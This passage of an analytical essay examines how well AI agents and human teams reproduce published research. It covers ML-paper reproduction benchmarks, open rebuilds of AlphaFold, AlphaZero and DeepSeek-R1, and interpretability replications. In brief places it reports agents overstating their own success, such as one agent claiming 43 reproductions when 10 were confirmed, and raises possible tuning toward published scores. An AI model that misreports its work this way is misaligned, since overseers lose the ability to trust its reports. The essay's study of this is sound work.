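Across all four agents, 22 percent of attempts succeeded when code was available and 10 percent when it wasn't. The best agent on papers without code was Muse Spark 1.2, which reproduced five. The other two models were Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7.

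DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop from 14 papers to 4 is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.007), but its drop from 14 to 9 could easily be (p ≈ 0.23). The other three agents reproduced about as many papers without weights as with them, to within nine percentage points. RECLAIM is therefore much better evidence that code matters than that weights do. One reason the weights didn't clearly help may be that a fuller release gives an agent more files to confuse. Agents measured the wrong released file or model in 18 of 136 attempts with the weights, and in 9 of 132 with only code and data.

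As in the comparison by Gundersen and colleagues, the papers with code were different papers from those without, so part of the gap may exist because more careful authors release their code. Isolating the effect of code would require hiding it for some of the 34 fully released papers and running the agents again. The AutoExperiment benchmark comes closer to this. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, it removes up to five functions from the working code of four papers, so the same paper appears with more or less of its code.

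Salunkhe and colleagues chose nearly equal numbers of papers in each state, but most NeurIPS papers have code. Of the 687 papers they could classify, 33 percent had code, data and weights, 44 percent lacked only weights, and 13 percent had no code. The rest could not be used in the test. Weighting DeepSeek-V4-Flash's three rates by these shares gives about 30 percent for the conference, although the test excluded papers whose experiments were very expensive or needed a paid service.

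These rates are rough because each agent tried each paper only once and there were few papers. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 26 to 58 percent for the 41 percent rate and 7 to 31 percent for the 15 percent rate. The test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the strongest agents might do much better. It also had no human baseline, and Raff's 63.5 percent without code isn't a fair comparison because he could work on a paper for years and judged success differently.

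### How the attempts failed

A language model read the transcripts and gave most attempts one main label:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the target | 72 |
| Ran a faithful experiment but missed the target | 76 |
| Rewrote the method without checking it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released file or model | 38 |
| Failed before getting any number | 31 |
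| Could not build or install the software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 13 |
| Repeated a number that came with the release | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

The graders confirmed 73 reproductions, one more than the table shows, because one of them has a different label.

The most common mistake, made in 63 cases, was to rewrite the method without checking the new version. In 38 of these cases there was no released code, so the agent had to write its own. In the other 25, the agent wrote a new version even though code was available. Successful agents usually ran the authors' main program: it was run in 58 of 73 successes, compared with 160 of 299 labelled failures. When successful agents had to rebuild something, they checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before using much processor time on it.

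A paper can make such checks easier by reporting intermediate numbers as well as the final result. For example, if it gives the model's size and the score of a simple baseline, someone reproducing the work can catch a mistake in either before starting the main experiment.

The two strongest agents were less likely than the two weakest to leave a rewritten method unchecked, but no less likely to measure the wrong file. Inconsistent publications partly explain the wrong-file errors. For seven papers, the settings published with the model differed from those in the text, and an agent or a person could get a plausible result from either.

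Software failures depended partly on the hardware, because several packages had no prebuilt version for the processors in the researchers' cluster. MiniMax-M2.7 often failed for this reason, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash once built the missing package from source and continued.

The agents also judged their own results poorly. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, but the graders confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the graders confirmed 27, so it left at least eight successes unclaimed. An experimenter who can't tell whether a reproduction succeeded doesn't have the originators' capability, even when the result is correct.

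Instructions that force an agent to check its work may help. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, an agent turned each of a paper's claims into a target and could not finish until its files contained evidence for every target. The twelve runs, on four papers, matched all 158 recorded targets. This is far better than the RECLAIM results, but the agents chose the targets themselves and divided the papers differently from run to run. Four papers are also too few to show how well the method would work on a broad sample.

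### Compute the agents did not use

The agents used 1,888 of the 10,208 H100 hours available to them. Failed attempts used 29 percent of their budget on average. On the twelve papers that needed the most compute, the agents made 48 attempts, used 6.2 percent of the available time, and reproduced one result.

Salunkhe and colleagues suggest that papers which cost more to reproduce are also more complicated, since they more often require training a model from scratch. A larger budget would not have helped an agent that had misunderstood the experiment. But many attempts ended while the agent could still have tried something else. The agents rarely persisted like the Glasgow physicists, who learned from Checkhov to keep adjusting their sapphire for days after the readings had settled.

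Time does matter when the limit is tight. Salunkhe and colleagues cite NatureBench, a test that allows four hours per task, where 24.4 percent of failures came from a lack of time or budget. Their own attempts cost about $12 each, or $66 per confirmed reproduction, so a group with a few hundred dollars could try the same paper many times. They made only one attempt per agent, so their results don't show how much the success rate would rise with twenty.

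### PaperRepro's definition of tacit knowledge

Agents in RECLAIM received no special help filling the gaps in a paper. *What Papers Don't Tell You* adapted Collins's three categories and built PaperRepro, a system that looks in a different place for the missing decisions in each category.

| Resources | What the agent has | Decisions it can now make |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | The paper | Documented |
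| R₁ | Also the papers it cites, with their code | Relational |
| R₂ | Also the errors, logs and scores from running its own attempt | Somatic |
| R₃ | Also the papers, code and run results of similar work across the community | Collective |

Let Φ be the set of all decisions needed to reproduce the authors' code, and write R ⊢ φ if an agent can correctly make decision φ with resources R. The paper's tacit knowledge is then

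K = { φ ∈ Φ : R₀ ⊬ φ and R₃ ⊢ φ }

The agent cannot make some decisions from the paper alone but can make them with all the resources. For example, a recommendation method called PGL needs a graph that links similar items. In the code of related papers, PaperRepro found two ways to build such a graph and chose the one that matched PGL's official code.

Under this definition, whether a decision is tacit depends on the agent, because a stronger agent may infer from the paper a decision that a weaker one can make only with related code.

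The researchers tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers on recommendation, time series and graph learning. Their measure was the gap between the score P of the official code and the score P̂ of the agent's code:

gap = |P − P̂| / max(P, P̂)

A program that didn't run counted as scoring zero, which gives a gap of 100 percent. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04 percent, compared with 34.72 percent for the best rival system. Both used the language model Claude Opus 4.5.

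### What the PaperRepro ablations measure

The researchers also removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 10.77% | 9.94% |
| No analysis of related papers' code | 21.77% | 25.44% |
| No lessons from the wider community | 36.88% | 38.66% |
| No selection of relevant papers | 44.33% | 47.66% |
| No corrections after running the code | 49.55% | 52.33% |

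Losing the feedback from running the code reduced performance the most. A first draft of a program often contains an ordinary error that stops it, and a crash counts as a gap of 100 percent, so this result doesn't mean that most of the missing knowledge was subtle experience.

Selecting the relevant papers mattered more than analysing their code. The gap was about twice as large with the selection switched off as with the analysis switched off, so the wrong related papers may be worse than none. The community lessons also depend on the selection, so this comparison doesn't completely separate the two effects.

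A more serious problem with the main result is that the gap measures almost the same difference that PaperRepro works to reduce. PaperRepro runs its program, compares the score with the published one, and edits the code until the difference is small or its budget runs out. A rebuilder may legitimately use the published number, as Sibum did with Joule's experiment, but an agent can also reach it by changing settings until two mistakes cancel out. Experts who read the code gave PaperRepro 8.49 out of 10 and the best competing system 6.23, which is some evidence that PaperRepro did more than adjust its code to match the published score.

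PaperRepro also had many related papers to draw on. For the recommendation and time series papers, it reused or adapted code from related papers for more than 70 percent of its first draft. A line of research that only a few people ever pursued would have far fewer related papers.

### Whether the categories match Collins's

PaperRepro's categories only partly overlap with Collins's, and the relational ones are the closest match. Related code can often supply details that authors omit because they assume readers know them, but it won't reveal a trick that only one group used, even though Collins would also call that trick relational.

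PaperRepro uses "somatic" for whatever an agent learns by running a program and reading the errors. This is closer to Taber's point about learning from falls than to the bodily skills Collins meant. The word here describes how the agent gets the knowledge, which may be as simple as the correct dimensions of a table of numbers.

PaperRepro's collective category conflicts with Collins's, because Collins did not expect anyone to write collective knowledge down. PaperRepro collects patterns that recur in many programs, such as useful training tricks, and stores them as text that other language models can use. If an agent can do this, the patterns were explicit enough to be what Collins called relational knowledge. The results therefore show that agents can recover many unwritten conventions of programming, but they don't test Collins's claim about social knowledge.

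### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, invited the public to use agents to reproduce ICML papers from 15 July to 2 August 2026 (*ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). Participants recorded their attempts in public logbooks, and a language model judged each attempt claim by claim. Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, allowed them to use released code and told them to attempt a reproduction even if no code had been released.

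*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid), the organisers' summary, reports 1,221 participants and 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge accepted every claim for 266 papers (12 percent) and at least one claim for 51 percent. It marked at least one claim as false or disputed for 23 percent. Many other claims were undecided because something was missing from the release or the test was too small.

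Some of the errors participants found were real, including a faulty theorem, a loss function that differed between the theory and the code, and padding that distorted an evaluation. Authors confirmed several findings and began corrections. However, human review showed that some claimed refutations were wrong.

The figure of 266 is hard to compare with RECLAIM's rates because participants chose their own papers and mostly decided how hard to try. Hugging Face (2026) awarded two points for each claim fully reproduced or refuted and one for a small-scale test. It also let participants replace a commercial language model with a similar open one if the model was not the paper's own contribution. It still counted these as full reproductions, although changing the model makes the experiment a replication.

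The scoring rewarded quantity. In an unsigned reply to a post by ProCreations, who came second, the writer counted 352 logbooks by ProCreations and 363 by the winner in the public records, or almost 20 a day each. Some attempts by other participants tested very little. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena examined a paper about running language models on long texts by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 ten mathematics problems. JIghomena expected credit for two small-scale tests.

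The automated judge read only what a participant had put in the logbook. According to the same reply, there were 405 cases, across 240 papers, in which the judge accepted a claim in one logbook and rejected the same claim in another. The reply's figures are unverified, but Abid gives a similar count of 242 papers with conflicting results.

One of these conflicts concerned a mathematical claim about values up to and including 2/3. One participant tested the endpoint at 60 model sizes, and the claim failed. Another tested smaller values, found that the claim held, and explained away a miss at 0.66 as slow convergence. The judge accepted both conclusions because each fitted the evidence in that participant's logbook. It had instructions to distrust the agents' assessments of their own work, but that doesn't help when an honest participant has tested the wrong case. An expert in the subject would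 probably have asked about the endpoint.

### MirrorCode and a program that still works

Anyone rebuilding work from a paper can compare their results only with the numbers the authors chose to print. In MirrorCode, a 2026 benchmark by Tom Adamczewski and colleagues, agents have a working program to compare with. They cannot read its code, but they can run it on any input and see the output. Salunkhe and colleagues describe the task as rebuilding entire programs this way.

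An agent can check each part of its version against the working program before starting the next. The TEA laser builders could do something similar when they visited a laboratory with a working laser, and could also question its owners. A research group that is about to stop could give later rebuilders part of this advantage by archiving a version of its software that still runs and its trained models.

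MirrorCode agents also stopped early. In 97.4 percent of runs, they submitted their work before using half of their budget, usually once the visible tests passed. They had a better reason to stop than the RECLAIM agents, who often gave up without checking anything, but visible tests may miss faults elsewhere in the program.

### What agents may remember from training

An agent may reproduce a result because the code was in its training data. PaperBench's rules barred agents from using the authors' code during the task, but they could not rule out earlier exposure in training. All the models in RECLAIM came out after the papers they had to reproduce, and Salunkhe and colleagues warn that this may have raised the success rates for papers with released code. Memorization is less likely to help with papers that have no released code, so it may explain part of the difference between 41 and 15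 percent.

If an agent already remembers how to do an experiment, the test is a poor measure of what the paper contains. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants the experiment to work, but memory would help less with obscure research that few people had discussed or copied.

### A gap in the paper or in the agent

Unless the agent relied on memory, a success shows that the record was sufficient for that agent. A failure is much weaker evidence that the record was insufficient, because a better agent or a second attempt might have succeeded with the same material. In RECLAIM, the 76 attempts that ran a faithful experiment but missed the target are especially hard to interpret. The agent may have made a mistake, different hardware or random seeds may have changed the result, or the published number may have been wrong. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a person to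 repeat the work on the same machines.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed on 59 percent of the papers released with code, data and weights, compared with 88 percent of the papers without code. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about two-thirds of its failures without code would have happened even with a full release, because of the agent's weakness or problems that released code does not solve.

Released code can have such problems. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agent to check 100 papers from the same conference. The agent found code for 87 papers, but only 8 had code for every result it traced. It reported a median of seven discrepancies per paper. Machine learning researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged 1.7 percent incorrect, or 10 percent incorrect or trivial. RECLAIM needed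 only one central result from each paper, so many of these gaps would not have affected it, but someone continuing the whole line of research would run into more of them.

Giving agents the missing information is a more direct way to separate the two causes. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to extend published research instead of repeating it, which is closer to experimental capability. Hints written by people raised the success rate, so some of the failures were due to missing guidance. But even with the hints, the best agent succeeded less than 44 percent of the time. Researchers could run a similar test with PaperBench's addenda by comparing the same agent's scores with and without the authors' clarifications. The difference would estimate how much the clarifications helped.

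## Open reconstructions of frontier AI systems

The agents in RECLAIM had one processor and at most four days for each paper. Companies, universities and volunteers have used far more computing power and time to rebuild a few famous AI systems whose developers withheld the code, training data or weights. These rebuilds are natural experiments of a sort, since each developer chose what to release and outsiders then found out how much they could recover from it. But the developers didn't choose at random, and groups that failed had little reason to publish.

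| Original system | What its developers released at first | What they kept back | Rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero (2017) | Papers on the method | Code, weights and some details of the network | ELF OpenGo, Leela Chess Zero |
| GPT-3 (2020) | A paper and paid access | Weights and training code | OPT-175B |
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | A paper, a long supplement, a prediction program and weights | Training code and prepared training data | OpenFold |
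| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | A paper, a long supplement and a limited web server | All code and weights | Chai-1, Boltz-1, Protenix, OpenFold3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | A paper and weights | Training data and code | Open-R1, DAPO |

### Board games and GPT-3

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players. It had learned partly from hundreds of thousands of games between strong players. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019) write in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* that efforts to copy AlphaGo failed, largely because other groups could not easily get that many games.

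AlphaGo's successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, needed no human games. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, a search program uses both to play against itself, and the results train the network further. In late 2017, volunteers started Leela Chess Zero using the search and training methods DeepMind had published, filling the gaps with their own assumptions. Their home computers played the games and sent them to a central server, which trained a new network after every few tens of thousands of games. Leela took several months to reach grandmaster strength, while DeepMind had reported nine hours of training for chess on far more powerful hardware. In February 2019, Leela won a cup against other leading chess programs.

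Facebook rebuilt AlphaGo Zero as ELF OpenGo, which beat top human players 20–0. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that training took two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs), which comes to about 670,000 GPU hours. Later groups needed much less hardware. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, an open program that learned about 50 times more efficiently than ELF.

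OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and sold access to it, but did not release the weights. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) presented Meta's OPT-175B as comparable to GPT-3 and reported that developing it had a seventh of the carbon footprint. That figure is a poor measure of how much easier the second attempt was, because a carbon footprint also depends on where the electricity comes from.

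Zhang and colleagues also published their training logbook, which records infrastructure problems that papers usually leave out. It gives later builders something close to the account of difficulty that Collins asked for.

### AlphaFold 2 and OpenFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2 predicts this shape from the protein's amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other organisms. DeepMind's program let anyone make predictions, but it didn't let outsiders train a new version.

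Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt DeepMind's network so exactly that their program and DeepMind's could run each other's weights. They could therefore check their code for the network before training anything. If the two programs made different predictions with DeepMind's weights, the mistake had to be in that code.

The OpenFold team then trained a new model on 44 A100 GPUs. This took about 50,000 GPU hours, or about seven weeks if all 44 ran continuously. Training continued during much of the 2022 round of CASP, a contest in which groups predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes the training data, compared OpenFold with AlphaFold 2 on 90 targets from that contest. OpenFold averaged 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

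DeepMind's supplement gave nearly all the settings, and OpenFold's team copied them. One of the two remaining difficulties was choosing the extra training examples. DeepMind had enlarged its training set with 355,993 of the model's own predictions for proteins of unknown structure. Ahdritz and colleagues started from the same database and ended with 270,262, or 24 percent fewer. They suspect that they misread the first selection step, which the paper describes ambiguously, but the shortfall evidently did little harm.

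Some training runs also got stuck at an accuracy between 0.30 and 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the team let such a run continue for more than 10,000 steps, its accuracy would suddenly jump above 0.8. Ahdritz and colleagues could not determine whether this came from a bug in their code or from AlphaFold 2's method. Someone who had watched DeepMind's own runs might have known.

The team later found a way to avoid the problem. AlphaFold 2's training caps how much a badly predicted protein can count. In 90 percent of batches the cap applied to every protein, and the network learned very little from these batches early in training, when most errors exceed the cap. The team instead applied the cap to each protein independently, with a probability of 90 percent. The cap still applies to the same share of proteins on average, but the chance that it applies to every protein in a batch of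 132 falls from 90 percent to 0.9¹³², about one in a million. All 15 runs under the new rule learned quickly, whereas of five runs under the old rule, two learned quickly, two learned late and one did not learn.

### AlphaFold 3, published without code

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 although DeepMind had not released the code. Scientists could use the model only through a web server. A letter quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) complained that the server allowed ten predictions a day and could not handle new drug-like molecules, so nobody could test one of the paper's central claims. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*.

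DeepMind released AlphaFold3's code for non-commercial use that November. It gave the weights only to academics who asked for them, as Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reports. By then, other groups had nearly finished their own versions.

| Rebuild | Date | Developers | Accuracy compared with AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | October 2024 | Chai Discovery, a company | Similar on most measures in the Boltz-1 team's tests |
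| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | A group led from MIT | Similar on most measures, slightly lower on average |
| Protenix-v1 | February 2026 | ByteDance | Higher, according to its developers |
| OpenFold3-preview2 | March 2026 | A consortium led from Columbia University | Close for most kinds of molecule, lower for antibodies |

Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, began by reproducing the network from AlphaFold 3's supplement. They then changed several steps that looked odd. For one type of layer, the supplement gives the update

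a ← Attention(a) + Transition(a)

where a is the layer's current set of values. Here the second calculation can't use the result of the first, and nothing carries the old values forward. Wohlwend and colleagues replaced it with the more usual arrangement:

a ← a + Attention(a)
a ← a + Transition(a)

Wohlwend and colleagues also replaced a formula for weighting errors with one from an earlier paper on the same kind of model. A reader who has only the supplement can't tell whether the original formula is a misprint or a deliberate choice. This hardly matters to someone who wants accurate predictions, because they can try both formulas. Full-sized training cost too much, so Wohlwend and colleagues tested their changes on a smaller network and could not say how much each one contributed to the final model.

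Boltz-1 needed about a quarter of AlphaFold 3's computing time. On 541 test structures, the two models' accuracy in predicting how proteins bind to each other and to small molecules differed by no more than the margin of error. A separate test checked whether the predictions obeyed basic rules of chemistry, such as plausible distances between atoms. Of Boltz-1's top-ranked predictions, 43 percent passed, compared with about 58 percent of AlphaFold 3's. The team then added a step that corrects structures during prediction, and Boltz-1's pass rate rose to 97 percent.

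### OpenFold3 and the remaining gap

The consortium behind OpenFold released a first version of OpenFold3 in October 2025. Woody Sherman, who chairs the consortium's executive committee, told Science News that AlphaFold 3 was hard to reproduce because its creators know tricks and settings that aren't in the code or the supplement (*The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*).

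Ordinary mistakes also contributed. The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* lists three bugs in the first version. In one, the program multiplied the labels of two protein chains instead of checking whether they were the same, and in another it left out a filter for poor-quality template structures. Exchanging weights with the original, as the first OpenFold team did, would probably have exposed the first bug, but the report mentions no such test. The team also found that a mathematical library for one type of processor had made some of its RNA training structures chemically less plausible, a problem it could not have learned about from DeepMind's papers.

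The second version of OpenFold3 took 155,000 training steps on 256 H100 GPUs, and the OpenFold Consortium published its training data, weights and code in March 2026. The largest remaining weakness is with antibodies. Users of these models often generate many predictions for one target and keep the one with the highest confidence score. AlphaFold 3 improves more than its reconstructions as the number of predictions rises towards 1,000. For small molecules, OpenFold3 often produces a good structure but doesn't rank it first, which partly explains the gap there.

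Developers disagree about whether any reconstruction has caught up with AlphaFold 3. *Protenix*, from There's An AI For That, reports the ByteDance project's claim that Protenix-v1 outperforms AlphaFold 3 with the same training data cutoff, model size and computation per prediction. The OpenFold3 Team also tested Protenix-v1 and concluded that no reconstruction had fully matched AlphaFold 3 for every kind of molecule. This conclusion carries some weight because it applies to the team's own model too. The team found that its model and Protenix-v1 performed similarly on most tests, with each ahead on some. Outside researchers also found that earlier reconstructions trailed AlphaFold 3. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* places Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, slightly below AlphaFold 3, and *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* cites a benchmark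 in which AlphaFold 3 was well ahead of other models at fitting antibodies to their targets.

AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 are the most useful pair for comparing release states, because the same laboratory published both and overlapping groups rebuilt them. OpenFold's team could check its work against AlphaFold 2's program and weights, and matched its accuracy in about a year. OpenFold3 was close to AlphaFold 3 but still behind it after 22 months, although its team had more hardware and, from November 2024, DeepMind's code. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of withholding weights, since AlphaFold 3 handles many more kinds of molecule and is harder to build.

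The rebuilders regained something close to experimental capability. Ahdritz and colleagues retrained OpenFold on deliberately reduced data to study how it learns, which outsiders could not do with DeepMind's program. *Boltz-2* extends the method to predict how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. Newer projects include OpenDDE, an attempt to reproduce companies' private drug-design systems, described in a July 2026 preprint. According to BioAtlas, few outsiders have yet tested the claim that it equals them.

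### DeepSeek-R1 and DAPO

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, but did not publish the details of its method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities. It published the weights and a paper describing the method, but not the training data or code.

Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project within days to supply both. Its first planned step was to have R1 write out solutions to problems and train smaller models on those solutions. This is an effective way to pass on an ability when the original model is available, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have recreated R1 from the paper.

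The DAPO project, by ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, came closer to testing that. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 percent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, after applying reinforcement learning to a public model, Qwen2.5-32B. *DAPO* (2025), which appeared two months after R1, reports that a plain implementation of GRPO, the method in DeepSeek's paper, reached only 30 percent with the same model. The team then added five techniques cumulatively.

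| Version | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | 2 |
| Penalize very long answers gradually | 41 | 3 |
| Average the loss over all tokens together | 42 | 1 |
| Use only questions with both right and wrong answers | 50 | 8 |

The first technique ignores answers that hit the length limit before they are finished. By default, the program marks these answers as wrong, which may penalize sound reasoning just for being long. Ignoring them made training steadier.

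The second changes the clipping range that GRPO inherits from PPO. With the usual limit of 0.2, training has no incentive to raise a token's probability from 1 percent to more than 1.2 percent in one update. The team had noticed that the model soon wrote nearly identical answers to the same question. To let unlikely tokens gain probability faster, the team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and kept the lower limit at 0.2.

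The gradual penalty begins at 16,384 tokens and reaches its maximum at 20,480. For an answer of n tokens between those lengths, the program adds

(16,384 − n) / 4,096

to the reward. An answer of 18,432 tokens therefore loses half a point, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Averaging over all tokens brought only one more point, but the paper credits it with steadier training and a healthier growth in the length of answers.

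In GRPO, if all 16 answers to a question are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens with more questions as the model improves. As its last technique, the team therefore kept generating answers until it had a full batch of questions with mixed results.

The individual gains are less certain than the total, since the last technique might have added more or less than 8 points if it had come first. The table gives one score per version, with no measure of how much scores vary between training runs. The final three-point lead over DeepSeek is also small, equal to about one of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. DAPO needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek, but each step could involve generating many answers that the program then discarded.

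The DAPO paper suggests that DeepSeek may have left out critical details, and the 17-point shortfall of plain GRPO is good evidence that something important was missing. The missing piece could also have been in the unpublished training data. DAPO can't settle this, because its team reached a similar score with its own method and never learned how DeepSeek had reached 47. That is enough for anyone who wants a working method, but not for someone who wants to understand why R1 behaved as it did.

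### Help from the original system

Most of these groups had more than a paper to work from. OpenFold's team used AlphaFold 2 to predict the roughly 270,000 extra structures in its training set, because training a separate model to do this would have cost too much. OpenFold was therefore trained partly on predictions from the system it was supposed to reproduce.

An experiment by Ahdritz and colleagues suggests that AlphaFold 2's predictions contributed modestly to OpenFold's accuracy. They trained OpenFold without those predictions, on 10,000 experimentally determined protein chains, and it passed an accuracy of 0.81 within 7,000 steps. A model trained on the full data peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps. OpenFold could evidently learn most of its skill without the predictions, but a fully trained version reached 0.90, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained without them could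 match that.

The AlphaFold 3 rebuilds also depend on each other. Wei explains in *Behind the scenes* that OpenFold supplied sequence alignments and predicted structures for training Boltz, Protenix, Chai-1 and OpenFold3. OpenFold3's training set contains another 13 million structures that its team predicted with AlphaFold 2's weights, following DeepMind's description. Because the four successes share so much material, they are weaker evidence about AlphaFold 3's paper than four independent ones would be. The same thing happened in Go, where volunteers sometimes trained Leela Zero, which inspired Leela Chess Zero, on games from ELF's stronger networks.

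Some rebuilders could also talk to the original developers. The OpenFold3 Team thanks the AlphaFold 3 team for "helpful discussions and feedback", without recording what they discussed. Researchers also take know-how with them when they change employers, and papers rarely mention this. So none of these cases can show what a group would achieve with the text alone. AlphaZero probably comes closest, since its rebuilders had no weights or code from DeepMind.

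### Knowing that it can be done

Most Go researchers outside DeepMind had not expected a program of champion strength so soon. After AlphaGo Zero, they knew a network could learn the game without human examples, and they knew roughly how to train one. This knowledge kept volunteers contributing to Leela through months of weak play, when they might otherwise have concluded that the method didn't work.

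A published score can also show a team that its reconstruction is missing something. The DAPO team could have taken 30 for the limit of the method if it had not known that DeepSeek reached 47 from the same starting model. OpenFold's stuck runs would have looked like failures of the idea if AlphaFold 2 had not existed. The Moscow figure for sapphire helped the Glasgow physicists in the same way.

A published score helps rebuilders more when it is for a public model. OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed that a high score was possible, but did not disclose the model's size or training. DeepSeek's score of 47 was for a model that anyone could download, so a rebuilder who scored lower could rule out the starting model as the cause. A research group can give later rebuilders this advantage with little effort by reporting at least one result on a public model.

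Tanksley and Wunsch argue that rebuilding a system is difficult but far easier than inventing it. This is plausible, though nobody has measured the difference. Boltz-1's saving of three-quarters covers only the training of the final model. It excludes DeepMind's work on ideas it abandoned, which may have used more resources than anything else.

### Why the rebuilds outdid the laser copies

Selection is part of the answer. Collins looked for every British laboratory that was trying to build a TEA laser, including those that were failing, whereas an AI rebuild becomes known when it works. Nobody has a list of the groups that tried to copy AlphaFold 3 and gave up. The failed copies of AlphaGo are recorded only in a sentence of a paper about a later success. *DAPO* cites seven other works whose developers had trouble reproducing DeepSeek's results. The success rate among all serious attempts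 must be lower than these famous cases suggest, possibly much lower.

The AI reconstructions also differ from the laser builds. DeepMind's supplements contain numbered algorithms and tables of settings, while the early laser articles left out most of what a builder needed. Software can copy a calculation exactly, so AI rebuilders did not have to learn physical details such as how smoothly to file an electrode. A rebuilder whose score rises to 36 also knows that the last change helped, but a builder whose laser produces only arcs learns very little from it. People accept a rebuild that reaches the same score by a different method, just as they would have accepted a laser of a different design.

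Money made much of this possible. AlphaFold 3's licence excluded commercial use, which gave drug companies a strong reason to support an open version. Novo Nordisk, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and others lent computing power to OpenFold3, and five companies joined a scheme to train it further on their private data. Facebook (now Meta) and ByteDance could pay for their own hardware. Leela Chess Zero had no such backing, but some of the millions of people who play chess enjoyed donating computer time to it.

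A small research agenda doesn't have that many customers or fans. This may matter less if its experiments are cheap, and even OpenFold reached about 90 percent of its final accuracy with 1,500 GPU hours, 3 percent of its total GPU hours. It would be harder to replace the months of work by skilled people, who chose to reconstruct AlphaFold 3 because they already wanted to use it. They could also score their results against thousands of experimentally determined structures. In a line of research with no agreed test of success, even a well-funded team could not tell how close its reconstruction was to the original.

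## Independent replication of interpretability results

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a part of AI alignment, try to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. More outsiders have tried to replicate findings in this field than in any other part of alignment. The people who rebuilt AlphaFold could score their work against known protein structures, but interpretability has no equivalent, so an explanation may be wrong even if every measurement behind it is right.

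Suppose a paper reports that switching off one part of a network cuts its accuracy at addition from 99 to 12 percent, and concludes that the part carries digits from one column to the next. A second group may replicate the measurement by also getting 12 percent. It may show that the method works on a different network by using the same procedure to find a similar part there. Or it may confirm the interpretation by showing that the part does the carrying, and not some other job that addition needs, such as reading the digits. Either of the first two outcomes can occur without the third.

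| Finding | What outsiders had to work with | Contact with the originators |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition (2023) | Paper and code, for a network anyone can train | Two originators joined one follow-up, none known for another |
| Induction heads (2022) | Paper, with closed models | One originator later built open tools |
| Indirect-object circuit (2022) | Paper, code and public weights | Not known |
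| Sparse autoencoders (2023) | Two papers, one on open models and one on a closed model | Two groups working separately |
| Attribution graphs (2025) | Paper, with a closed model, and later open code | An originator joined one replication, none known for another |
| Introspection (2025) | Paper, with closed models | None known |
| Global workspace (2026) | Paper, with a closed model, and ready-made tools for open models | One group had an advance draft, none known for the others |

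### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 55 + 71 gives 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples suddenly rose, an effect called grokking.

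They worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the two angles with a school identity,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. If k is 1, the answers on either side of the correct one score 0.998 of the maximum, which is too close to be reliable. The network therefore uses several values of k, whose near misses fall on different answers, and adds up the scores.

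Ablation can test this explanation. If it is right, removing the few frequencies the network supposedly uses should ruin its performance on new examples, and removing all the others should do no harm. Both ablation measures changed steadily well before the sudden rise in accuracy, which suggests that the circuit had been forming all along. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, later researchers explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They used this account to predict two new effects and then observed both, which is a harder test than fitting old data.

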